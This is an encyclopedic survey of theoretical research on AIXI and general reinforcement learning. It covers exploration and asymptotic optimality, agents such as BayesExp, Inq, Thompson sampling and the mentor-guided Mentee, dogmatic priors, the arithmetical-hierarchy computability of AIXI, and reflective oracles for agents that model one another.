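DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, shared some of their design at that scale. It learns a model of its environment and plans in it with Monte Carlo tree search, as Veness's agent did. Its internal states are trained to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reproduce the observations, which is close to what Hutter wanted from Φ. However, MuZero grew out of DeepMind's Go programs, so the similarity doesn't prove that it borrowed from feature reinforcement learning.

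### Later approximations, 2022–2026

Work on direct approximations of AIXI continued on a small scale. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) combined the two approaches. Its agent describes the history with logical statements, selects useful ones with a version of Hutter's cost function, and runs context tree weighting on the resulting states. Veness and colleagues had suggested part of this in their first paper, which proposed replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history.

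A designer still had to supply the possible questions in advance. A Bayes mixture can only move weight among the models it contains, so more data won't correct a flaw they all share. A practical agent, unlike AIXI, has to leave out nearly all computable environments. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a person add models while the agent is running. In an epidemic, for example, an official might realise that infections follow a pattern none of the existing models can express, and add one that can.

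The agent DynamicHedgeAIXI can take in new models from a person while it runs. It is hard to decide how much weight to give a new model, because it was not tested on the earlier data. The agent handles this by adjusting its prior over time with a variant of Hedge, an algorithm that reduces each model's weight according to its mistakes. In tests on several tasks, including the control of epidemics on large contact networks, the agent quickly took up new knowledge and improved. The method depends on a person who can supply a useful model, so it shifts part of the learning problem from the agent to that person.

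In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI. According to the abstract in Hutter's bibliography, it predicts its own future actions, relying on learning instead of AIXI's exhaustive search, and they proved that it converges to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which does not use a model of its environment. The paper compares a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting, with Veness's agent. Both use the same context depth and planning horizon, Veness's agent keeps its original default settings, and the tasks include the 4×4 grid from 2009.

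## Exploration and asymptotic optimality, 2010–2021

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average over a long enough life, in every computable environment. In some environments AIXI stops exploring too early and never finds the best policy, and Orseau extended the result to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. This was unexpected because researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents had a principled way to balance exploring against using what they already knew.

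Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example of how it happens in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent has two buttons. One always gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to the second button never giving a reward, ¼ to it giving 1 from the start, and ¼ to it starting at some later step. Each step's reward has 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's. Trying the second button once at the start is worthwhile because it gives an expected discounted average reward of 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it.

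But suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this button never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455, so the agent stays with the safe button for good. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent misses half the available reward from then on.

### Strong and weak optimality

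In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether some other agent could succeed where AIXI fails. To make the question precise, they needed a measure of value that stays meaningful late in an agent's life. If γₖ is the weight on the reward at step k, and Γₜ is the sum of all weights from step t onwards, the value of a policy at step t is

V = (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

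or the expectation of this if the environment is random. Without the division by Γₜ, the value of every policy would shrink to zero, and a bad agent would look as good as a perfect one in the end.

The effective horizon is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead before the remaining discount weight falls to a fraction ε of its current value. With geometric discounting, where γₖ = γ^k, it is the smallest k for which γ^k ≤ ε. For a discount of 0.99 and an ε of 0.01, that is ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or 459 steps after rounding up. For a discount of 0.9, it is 44. Geometric discounting keeps the horizon constant throughout the agent's life, but other discounts can make it grow. If γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), the weight remaining at step t is 1/t, and the horizon for the same ε is 99t. Lattimore and Hutter wanted to allow for growing horizons because people tend to become less short-sighted as they get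 older.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero. AIXI can fail to meet even the weaker condition. In the two-button example, the gap is ½ at every step once the second button offers a reward, so the average gap also tends to ½.

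Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. In the two-door world from Hutter's book, an agent that opens the wrong door counts as optimal afterwards, because no policy could earn any reward behind that door. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that an agent could enter an inescapable "hell" and still meet their definition. They thought this was unavoidable for agents that learn in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

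### What the 2011 paper ruled out

Lattimore and Hutter began with deterministic policies, which map each history to a single action. They proved that no such policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount.

The proof needs only two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy can still play "down" occasionally, but it can't keep returning to long stretches of it. With a discount of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the remaining weight, so if the policy plays "down" on all of them, its value at the start of the stretch is at most about ⅜ instead of ½. If such stretches recurred forever, the policy's value would never converge to the optimal ½. So there must be a step T after which the policy never plays "down" 29 times in a row.

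A second environment behaves identically, except that 29 "downs" in a row after step T unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy produces the same history in both environments, so it still earns at most ½ per step, while a policy that always played "down" would have a value of about ¾.

No computable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can run the policy itself and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses, so the agent never receives any reward. Legg had used the same construction against predictors in 2006. Lattimore and Hutter didn't consider this a fatal problem for artificial intelligence, because such an environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and the world isn't usually set up to defeat one particular agent.

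With the far-sighted discount 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is asymptotically optimal, even an incomputable one. At step t, half of the remaining discount weight lies beyond step 2t. An environment can therefore hide a large reward that appears only after the agent has taken an inferior action from step t to step 2t. Each time an agent finishes such an attempt, it has spent half its life on it, so if it keeps making attempts forever, its lifetime average keeps dropping. An agent that stops after finitely many attempts will miss the reward in some environment.

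### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found an agent that is weakly optimal with probability 1. It works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the real one. At each step n, it also has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of about log n random actions. It spends roughly a hundred of its first million steps exploring, and the share of steps spent exploring keeps falling.

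The list contains the true environment, which the data never contradict, so the agent switches environments only finitely often and eventually settles on one, ν. Suppose that acting on ν lost the agent a substantial amount of value in a lasting share of its steps. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at such steps. Each burst has some fixed chance of randomly choosing the best actions for the true environment over a whole effective horizon. Eventually one would do so, and the outcome would contradict ν. Since the agent never abandons ν, acting on it must lose almost no value on average.

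"Sooner or later" in this argument can mean an extremely long time. If the logarithm is natural, the bursts reach a length of 459 steps only after about 10^199 steps, and a random burst of that length picks the right one of two actions every time with a probability of about 10^−138. The theorem shows that weak optimality is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a usable method.

It is also consistent with Hutter's theorem that AIXI is self-optimising wherever any agent is, though the two seem to clash. Self-optimising, as Lattimore and Hutter use the term, requires convergence on every history, including histories the agent would never have produced. The theorem doesn't apply to their agent because it converges only by choosing its own actions. They expected AIXI to become weakly optimal if it also explored in bursts.

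*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combined the Bayes-optimal policy with a separate exploring policy. In Jan Leike's later revision of this agent, BayesExp, the agent starts a burst of exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. During the burst, it follows the policy that it expects to change its beliefs the most. This change, called the information gain, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after the burst and its beliefs before. For example, an agent that learns which of two equally likely environments it is in gains one bit.

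In the two-button example, after the failure at step 100, a press at step 200 has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a reward and yields about 0.04 bits of information on average. AIXI never presses again, because the chance of reward is too small to justify it, but BayesExp does when its threshold has dropped far enough. BayesExp still explores less and less often, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy (finite initial uncertainty) can gain only a finite amount of information.

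### Counting mistakes

Asymptotic results put no limit on how long an agent takes to learn, but the group could prove stronger results for small enough classes of environments. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment consistent with its data. Sunehag and Hutter proved in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that this strategy works when the class is finite or compact.

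In the deterministic case, they also bounded the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy. If the agent acts on its favourite environment for a whole effective horizon without a surprise, it receives nearly all the reward it expected, which is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true environment. It can therefore fall short only within one horizon before a surprise, and each surprise eliminates a candidate environment. With ten candidates and a horizon of 459 steps, there are at most nine surprises and so at most about 4,100 bad steps.

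Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag extended this kind of count to random environments in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their agent knows that the true environment is one of N candidates, but the candidates can be of any kind, with no Markov property and no guarantee that the agent can return to an earlier state. For a fixed discount and tolerance, they proved that, with high probability, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than the tolerance below the optimum grows no faster than

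N × (log N)²

and that no agent can do much better in the worst case. Legg's row of buttons, with one candidate environment for each button, shows why the count has to grow with N.

Whether a single bound can hold for every environment in an infinite class depends on whether the class is compact, which means roughly that a finite number of its environments can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. The class of all computable environments isn't compact, because it contains rows of buttons of every length. For a finite set of environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved sample-complexity bounds for BayesExp that are the best possible in the worst case, and showed that it learns faster when the environment is easier than the worst case.

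Lattimore's doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, describes the programme behind these papers. He studied how much data an agent needs, setting aside how much computation it needs. This let him use agents that no computer can run and look for the largest class of environments in which learning is still possible. He found that learning is impossible in some extreme cases, but that some form of learning is usually possible if the class is not too large.

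### The inquisitive agent

Before 2019, nobody knew whether strong optimality was possible for the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, had proved convergence in mean for an agent that acts on environments drawn at random from its posterior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent that is strongly optimal provided its effective horizon doesn't keep growing.

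At every step, Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible, including expeditions it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min{ 1 / (m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that sets how readily it explores. If none of these draws succeeds, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The cap in the formula gives one-step expeditions at most half of the total probability, two-step expeditions at most a sixth and three-step expeditions at most a twelfth.

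The impossibility proof of 2011 covers only deterministic policies, so Inq's success doesn't contradict it. The proof relies on a step T after which the policy never again plays 29 "downs" in a row. A random policy may never reach such a step, because it can explore infinitely often even as its chance of exploring tends to zero, for example if that chance is 1/t at step t. The value of a random policy also averages over the agent's own future random choices, so a small chance of a low-reward expedition lowers the value only slightly.

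For the same reason, Inq never commits to an expedition. An agent that committed to 29 "downs" would do so infinitely often, and its value would drop sharply each time. Inq makes a new random draw at every step, so even halfway through an expedition it will most likely go back to the best known action.

Random exploration alone would not be enough. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can miss something that happens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because on average it explores at just one of those steps (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much it still has to learn. If some expedition kept offering a substantial amount of information, Inq would complete it again and again and gain an infinite amount in total, which is impossible with a finite-entropy prior. So the information available tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring.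 Inq can then predict the outcome of any plan within a fixed horizon and choose the best one. To get a prior with finite entropy, Cohen and colleagues had to make the weights 2^(−K(ν)) fall off slightly faster.

This is the strongest form of optimality anyone had proved for so large a class, but again the guarantee sets no time limit for reaching it. To complete an expedition of 29 steps, Inq has to draw it 29 times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1 in 25,230, so the chance of completing it is less than 1 in 10^127. Inq is also incomputable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, random or otherwise, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

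They tested a simplified Inq in small grid worlds with one cell that dispensed rewards. On a 10×10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20×20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which tends to act at random when the environment it samples places the reward beyond its planning range. All three agents planned only six steps ahead, so the tests give some evidence of how well inquisitiveness works as a rule of thumb, but little about the theorem.

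### Exploration and destruction

Cohen and colleagues had already noted, as a weakness of their 2019 result, that an agent that "commits suicide" on its first step, and earns nothing afterwards whatever it does, is asymptotically optimal. A year later, in the paper with the two buttons (published in a journal in 2021), they went further and showed that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually destroy itself if its environment keeps offering ways to do so.

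One of the three had wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to rule it out. Suppose a strongly optimal agent regularly finds itself near a cliff and has jumped only twice. Consider an environment that is identical to the real one until the third jump and gives the maximum reward forever after. This environment is computable and consistent with everything the agent has seen. Jumping there would have a value of 1, and an agent that never jumped again would fall short of that forever. A strongly optimal agent must do well in every computable environment, so it has to jump a third time. The same argument applies to every later jump.

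Under Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" lemma, the agent will carry out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If some plan destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With a 1 per cent risk each time, about 1 per cent of agents would survive 459 attempts, and none would survive for ever.

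The theorem therefore leaves two outcomes. Either the agent is destroyed, or it eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Both count as acting optimally from then on. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose every such opportunity without losing most of its other powers. A mental hospital, for example, may take even pens away from patients to stop them from harming themselves. For weakly optimal agents, the researchers proved a slightly weaker version, in which the opportunities may continue but take up a share of the agent's time that shrinks to zero.

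The word "incapacitated" is stronger than what the theorem proves. If engineers fenced off every cliff, destruction would be inaccessible in the theorem's sense, but the agent might have lost nothing that mattered. A chess program can't destroy itself by playing chess, and nobody would call it incapacitated. The result matters only where removing the danger would also stop the agent from doing most of what it is for. Cohen and colleagues believe this is true of advanced agents in the real world, but they support the claim with examples, not a proof.

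The proof also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. An agent already collecting nearly perfect rewards would have no reason to try anything else. The assumption is mild, and the known asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq, try everything even without it.

The class of environments matters more. The argument works because the agent can't rule out in advance that a third jump leads to endless reward. A designer could avoid the theorem by leaving such environments out of the class, but would have to know in advance which possibilities are safe to ignore. No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so no agent that can be built meets the conditions of the strong theorem exactly. The theorem also gives no estimate of when the end will come. It is evidence against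 asymptotic optimality as a design goal, but it doesn't predict how any particular machine will behave.

Seen this way, AIXI's failure to explore looks less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Most reinforcement learning research avoids the question by assuming that environments are ergodic, so that no mistake is final. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that rely on the bell curve often do only slightly worse when the noise has a different shape, but those that assume every mistake is reversible can fail completely when one isn't.

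### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed a more modest guarantee and an agent, Mentee, that meets it. Mentee never explores on its own. At each step it either lets a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon, choose the action or maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. Like Inq's probability of exploring, Mentee's probability of deferring rises with the expected information gain, which for Mentee includes information about what the mentor tends to do. They proved that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

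An agent that always deferred would also match its mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better. Mentee's guarantee depends on the mentor avoiding disaster and on the agent considering the mentor's policy possible. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can generalise badly and walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

An alternative is to let a person veto dangerous actions as they come up, which Cohen and colleagues consider the better solution when the person can recognise the danger. They designed Mentee for cases where a mentor would never carry out a complicated, fatal sequence of actions, but might not see what was wrong with it if an agent began it.

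In their test, Mentee explored a 10×10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps. The other agents explored until they fell into a trap. Only Mentee had access to the mentor, so the comparison illustrates the theory but does not show that Mentee learns better in general.

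Cohen and colleagues liken the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to keep the surroundings safe enough for a child to learn from mistakes without permanent harm. The researchers knew of no formal guarantee stronger than matching a mentor but weaker than full asymptotic optimality, and left open whether one exists that doesn't lead an agent to destruction.

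## Priors, computability and games between agents, from 2014

Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too soon, but not how much damage a badly chosen prior can do. Jan Leike, one of Hutter's doctoral students in Canberra, worked that out with Hutter. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also covers how far AIXI is from being computable and what happens when several such agents learn about one another. "Nonparametric" means that the agent assumes only that the true environment belongs to some countable class, such as all computable environments.

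### The dogmatic prior

The universal prior depends on which universal Turing machine runs the programs. This choice hardly matters for prediction. If one machine can run another's programs after reading an extra 100 bits, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to any complexity, and so at most about 35 to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no similar guarantee limiting the effect of the choice of machine.

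For example, suppose an agent can "obey" or "deviate", and it considers two worlds possible. Obeying gives a reward of ½ per step in both. In the strict world, a single deviation ends all reward forever, while in the lenient world, deviating gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent assigns the strict world a probability of 0.9, so the expected reward for deviating is at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per step. This is less than ½, so the agent obeys.

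The agent also learns nothing by obeying, because both worlds then give a reward of ½ with certainty and Bayes' rule leaves its probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. If the world is lenient, the agent misses half the available reward forever, although one deviation would have shown it which world it was in. By contrast, the agent with two buttons in the 2020 example tried the second button before giving up on it.

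This strict world is fragile, because any reward other than ½ for obeying would refute it. Leike and Hutter removed that weakness. They took an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, and defined a world ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever. They then mixed the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

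The result is still a universal mixture, because the ξ inside it gives some weight to every computable environment. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to whatever happens, so their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or 0.9 and 0.1 for ε = 1/9. Departing from π then has an expected value of at most 0.1, and AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ is more than 1/9. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the risk of "hell" makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary policy.

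By their formula, the machine behind this prior needs only about four extra bits to run the original machine's programs. Switching to this machine would add about 1.4 to a predictor's error bound, but it could permanently limit AIXI to little more than a ninth of the best possible reward. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of them right, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin gets half right on average.

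Leike and Hutter also found a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two actions to choose from. The prior comes from a machine that reads the first m bits of each program as instructions to flip or keep the agent's actions. With m = 1, half the weight goes to programs that swap "left" and "right" and half to the same programs without the swap, so both actions have the same expected reward. For any m, all policies likewise have the same expected reward, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

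### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg had acknowledged that many other agents might share AIXI's Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

No rival to a policy π can do at least as well in every environment and better in some. To do better anywhere, the rival must act differently from π after some history. One environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action, and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there. This environment is computable even when π isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.

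AIXI also has the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence, but only if the agent and the test use the same machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test based on the ordinary prior. A test can just as easily be designed to give ordinary AIXI a low score. For example, the test can give a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which ordinary AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

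Even on a fair test, an agent can get a very high score without anything like AIXI's reasoning. With a discount of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. A lookup table of AIXI's actions over those steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI, though it would need an entry for every possible history.

Defenders of AIXI can argue that these machines are contrived. This argument is good against the prior that makes all actions equal, since its machine has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to change whenever the lifetime does. The argument is weaker against the dogmatic prior, which needs only a small change. It also requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has a satisfactory one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other. He looked for a stationary distribution, a weighting of machines that mutual simulation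 would leave unchanged, but none exists. One could require the chosen machine and some reference machine to simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

A better defence is that dogmatic priors work only if the policy they protect keeps earning some reward and the agent cares about the future. An agent that looks only one step ahead is not deterred by the threat of endless punishment, and AIXI with that horizon succeeds at sequence prediction. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is final, Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally if their effective horizon grows without limit. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, though not the results of actions it never tries.

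The remaining option is to add exploration, as Lattimore's BayesExp does. It is weakly optimal whichever machine is chosen, but it takes actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the machine, though it could still serve as a gold standard. Their theorems show that any proof of AIXI's good behaviour across all computable environments has to assume something about the prior, but not that a typical prior makes AIXI behave badly.

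### How incomputable AIXI is

AIXI also depends on calculations that no computer can complete. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how uncomputable it is on a standard scale, the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the logical form of their definitions.

The lowest level, Δ₁, holds the problems that a program can decide. A set is in Σ₁ if a number k belongs to it exactly when there is some n that passes a mechanical test together with k. The set of programs that eventually halt is in Σ₁, because the test can check whether program k halts within n steps. The complement of a Σ₁ set is in Π₁, so the set of programs that run for ever is in Π₁. Σ₂ sets have the form "there is an n₁ such that for all n₂ the test succeeds", and Π₂ sets have the form "for all n₁ there is an n₂ such that the test succeeds". Each further level adds another alternation between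 "there is" and "for all". A set is in Δₙ if it is in both Σₙ and Πₙ.

The most important level in practice is Δ₂, which contains the limit-computable problems. A program can keep revising its answer to such a problem until it settles on the correct one, but there may be no way to tell when it has. For the halting problem, it can start with the answer "runs for ever", run the program in question, and change the answer if that program stops. No ordinary computer can solve problems above Δ₂, even in this way. Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent above this level would be useless as a guide to practical research.

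The table gives the upper limits they proved. "Near-optimal" means that the agent's value is always within some fixed ε of the best.

| Agent | Optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

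The level is one lower for a near-optimal agent because it does not have to resolve ties. If "left" is worth more than "right", increasingly accurate estimates of the two values will eventually show it. If they are worth exactly the same, which estimate is higher may keep changing, and no finite amount of computing can establish that the two are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss can ignore the difference, and that loss can even shrink towards zero as the agent ages. Hutter had earlier described AIXI with a fixed lifetime as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter proved this only for the near-optimal version.

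The revised definition in the last row changes how AIXI counts rewards. The universal mixture includes environments that stop producing observations, but Hutter's original formula for an infinite future counted only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. The revised formula adds up rewards as they arrive, so AIXI chooses the first. Because rewards are never negative, the sum never falls as the calculation extends further into the future, which makes it easier to approximate. Under the original definition, even a near-optimal AIXI is provably not limit-computable for some universal machines.

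No version of AIXI is computable on any universal machine. If one were, a variant of Legg's trick against predictors would work. A computable environment could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 until the agent acts differently from AIXI, and 1 from then on. AIXI would give this environment some positive weight w. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its expected reward would fall towards 0 and eventually below w. Acting differently would give an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI would not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

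### Thompson sampling

A near-optimal version of AIXI can therefore be approximated, but it still explores too little. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this problem while using the same Bayesian beliefs. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

In the two-button example, with a discount of 0.9 and a horizon of 44 steps, AIXI never presses the second button again after the failed press at step 100, because it assigns only a 1/103 chance to that button ever giving a reward. A Thompson sampler occasionally draws an environment in which the button already gives rewards, and then it presses. The chance of this in each round climbs towards 1 in 103. If the button starts giving rewards at step 200, the sampler will find out after roughly 5,000 steps on average and keep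 pressing it. If the button never gives a reward, the sampler tries it less and less often. After a failure at step k, the chance of another attempt in any one round is at most 1 in k + 3.

In a 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues proved that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including random ones. This means that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero. The agent may still make bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to zero.

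The proof relies on the posterior probability of the true environment never falling to zero. The agent therefore always has some chance of drawing the true environment and trying the best policy for it. A Bayesian agent's predictions about its own future become accurate over time, so it cannot keep being wrong about what that policy leads to. The posterior therefore concentrates on environments that agree with the true one about the policies that matter. The best policy for any of these environments is then very likely to be nearly the best for the true one.

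Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it follows each plan for a whole horizon. In one example from the paper, a large reward might follow two inferior actions in a row. After the first, the agent should turn back, but it continues because that is the best plan in the environment it has sampled. With a discount of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. Inq, the strongly optimal agent of 2019, avoids the problem by sampling again at every step.

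Leike and colleagues also proved that the agent's average regret per step tends to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discount is suitable. Regret is the expected reward the agent gives up compared with following the best policy from the start. An environment is recoverable if, for large t, an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy does almost as well from then on as one that behaved well throughout. A constant horizon makes this condition very demanding, because the environment must allow faster and faster recovery. With a horizon that grows roughly as the square root of the agent's age, many familiar environments are recoverable.

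This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, and among a hundred others exactly one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Over a hundred plays, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the 0.99 machine and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knows the best machine. The Thompson sampler tries about fifty machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. AIXI's caution is the better choice by the agent's own prior, and Thompson sampling does better only by the standard of eventually performing well in every environment.

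### Agents that model each other

All the optimality results above assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. AIXI's class contains only environments that a machine can simulate, and no machine can simulate AIXI. A world that contains another AIXI is therefore outside the class, and the usual learning guarantees don't apply.

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same known game repeatedly. They proved that if every player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, and plays a best response to its beliefs, then play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. They called the condition on the prior a "grain of truth".

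The condition is hard to meet because the best response to a class of strategies tends to be more complicated than anything in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays more in the current round but both players do better if both cooperate. Suppose the class contains the strategy "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever" and, for every t, a version that starts defecting at step t if it hasn't already. The best response to any mixture of these is to cooperate until the other player seems about to defect, then defect first. That response is also in the class, so the players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating or defecting for ever. If the class also contains tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last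 move, the best response is no longer in the class. Finding a large class that contains its own best responses became known as the grain of truth problem. Several impossibility theorems showed which combinations of properties such a class can't have.

The solution came from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it had given the award for Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, and Paul Christiano had introduced a device for programs that reason about each other.

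Simulation fails when two programs each need to know what the other will do, because neither can finish first. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", and the programs may consult the oracle too. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

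The freedom to answer at random lets the oracle avoid the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle said yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have said no. The reverse case fails in the same way. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it says yes and no with equal probability, which makes the program output 1 with a probability of exactly ½.

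Leike and colleagues took the class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. It includes every computable environment, and they proved that it also includes the Bayes mixture over the class. They also proved that the best policy for any environment in the class needs nothing beyond the oracle. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

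(V₁ − V₂ + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is more than ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the oracle has to answer yes, and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal. The ties that made exact AIXI so hard to compute do no harm here. Environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power are therefore in the class, and each agent has a grain of truth.

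Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano had proved that reflective oracles exist but gave no way to construct one. The 2016 paper showed that one such oracle is limit-computable. Its algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage k it answers the first k of them to a precision of 2^(−k), runs the programs they concern for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If no refinement of its current answers survives the check, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so each answer eventually settles. The oracle's freedom to randomise is also why it can't solve the halting problem, which would otherwise contradict this result.

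A grain of truth isn't enough for agents to reach an equilibrium when they don't know the game they are playing, because they may have dogmatic priors. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player always repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever after any change, neither ever adapts, and play never reaches an equilibrium.

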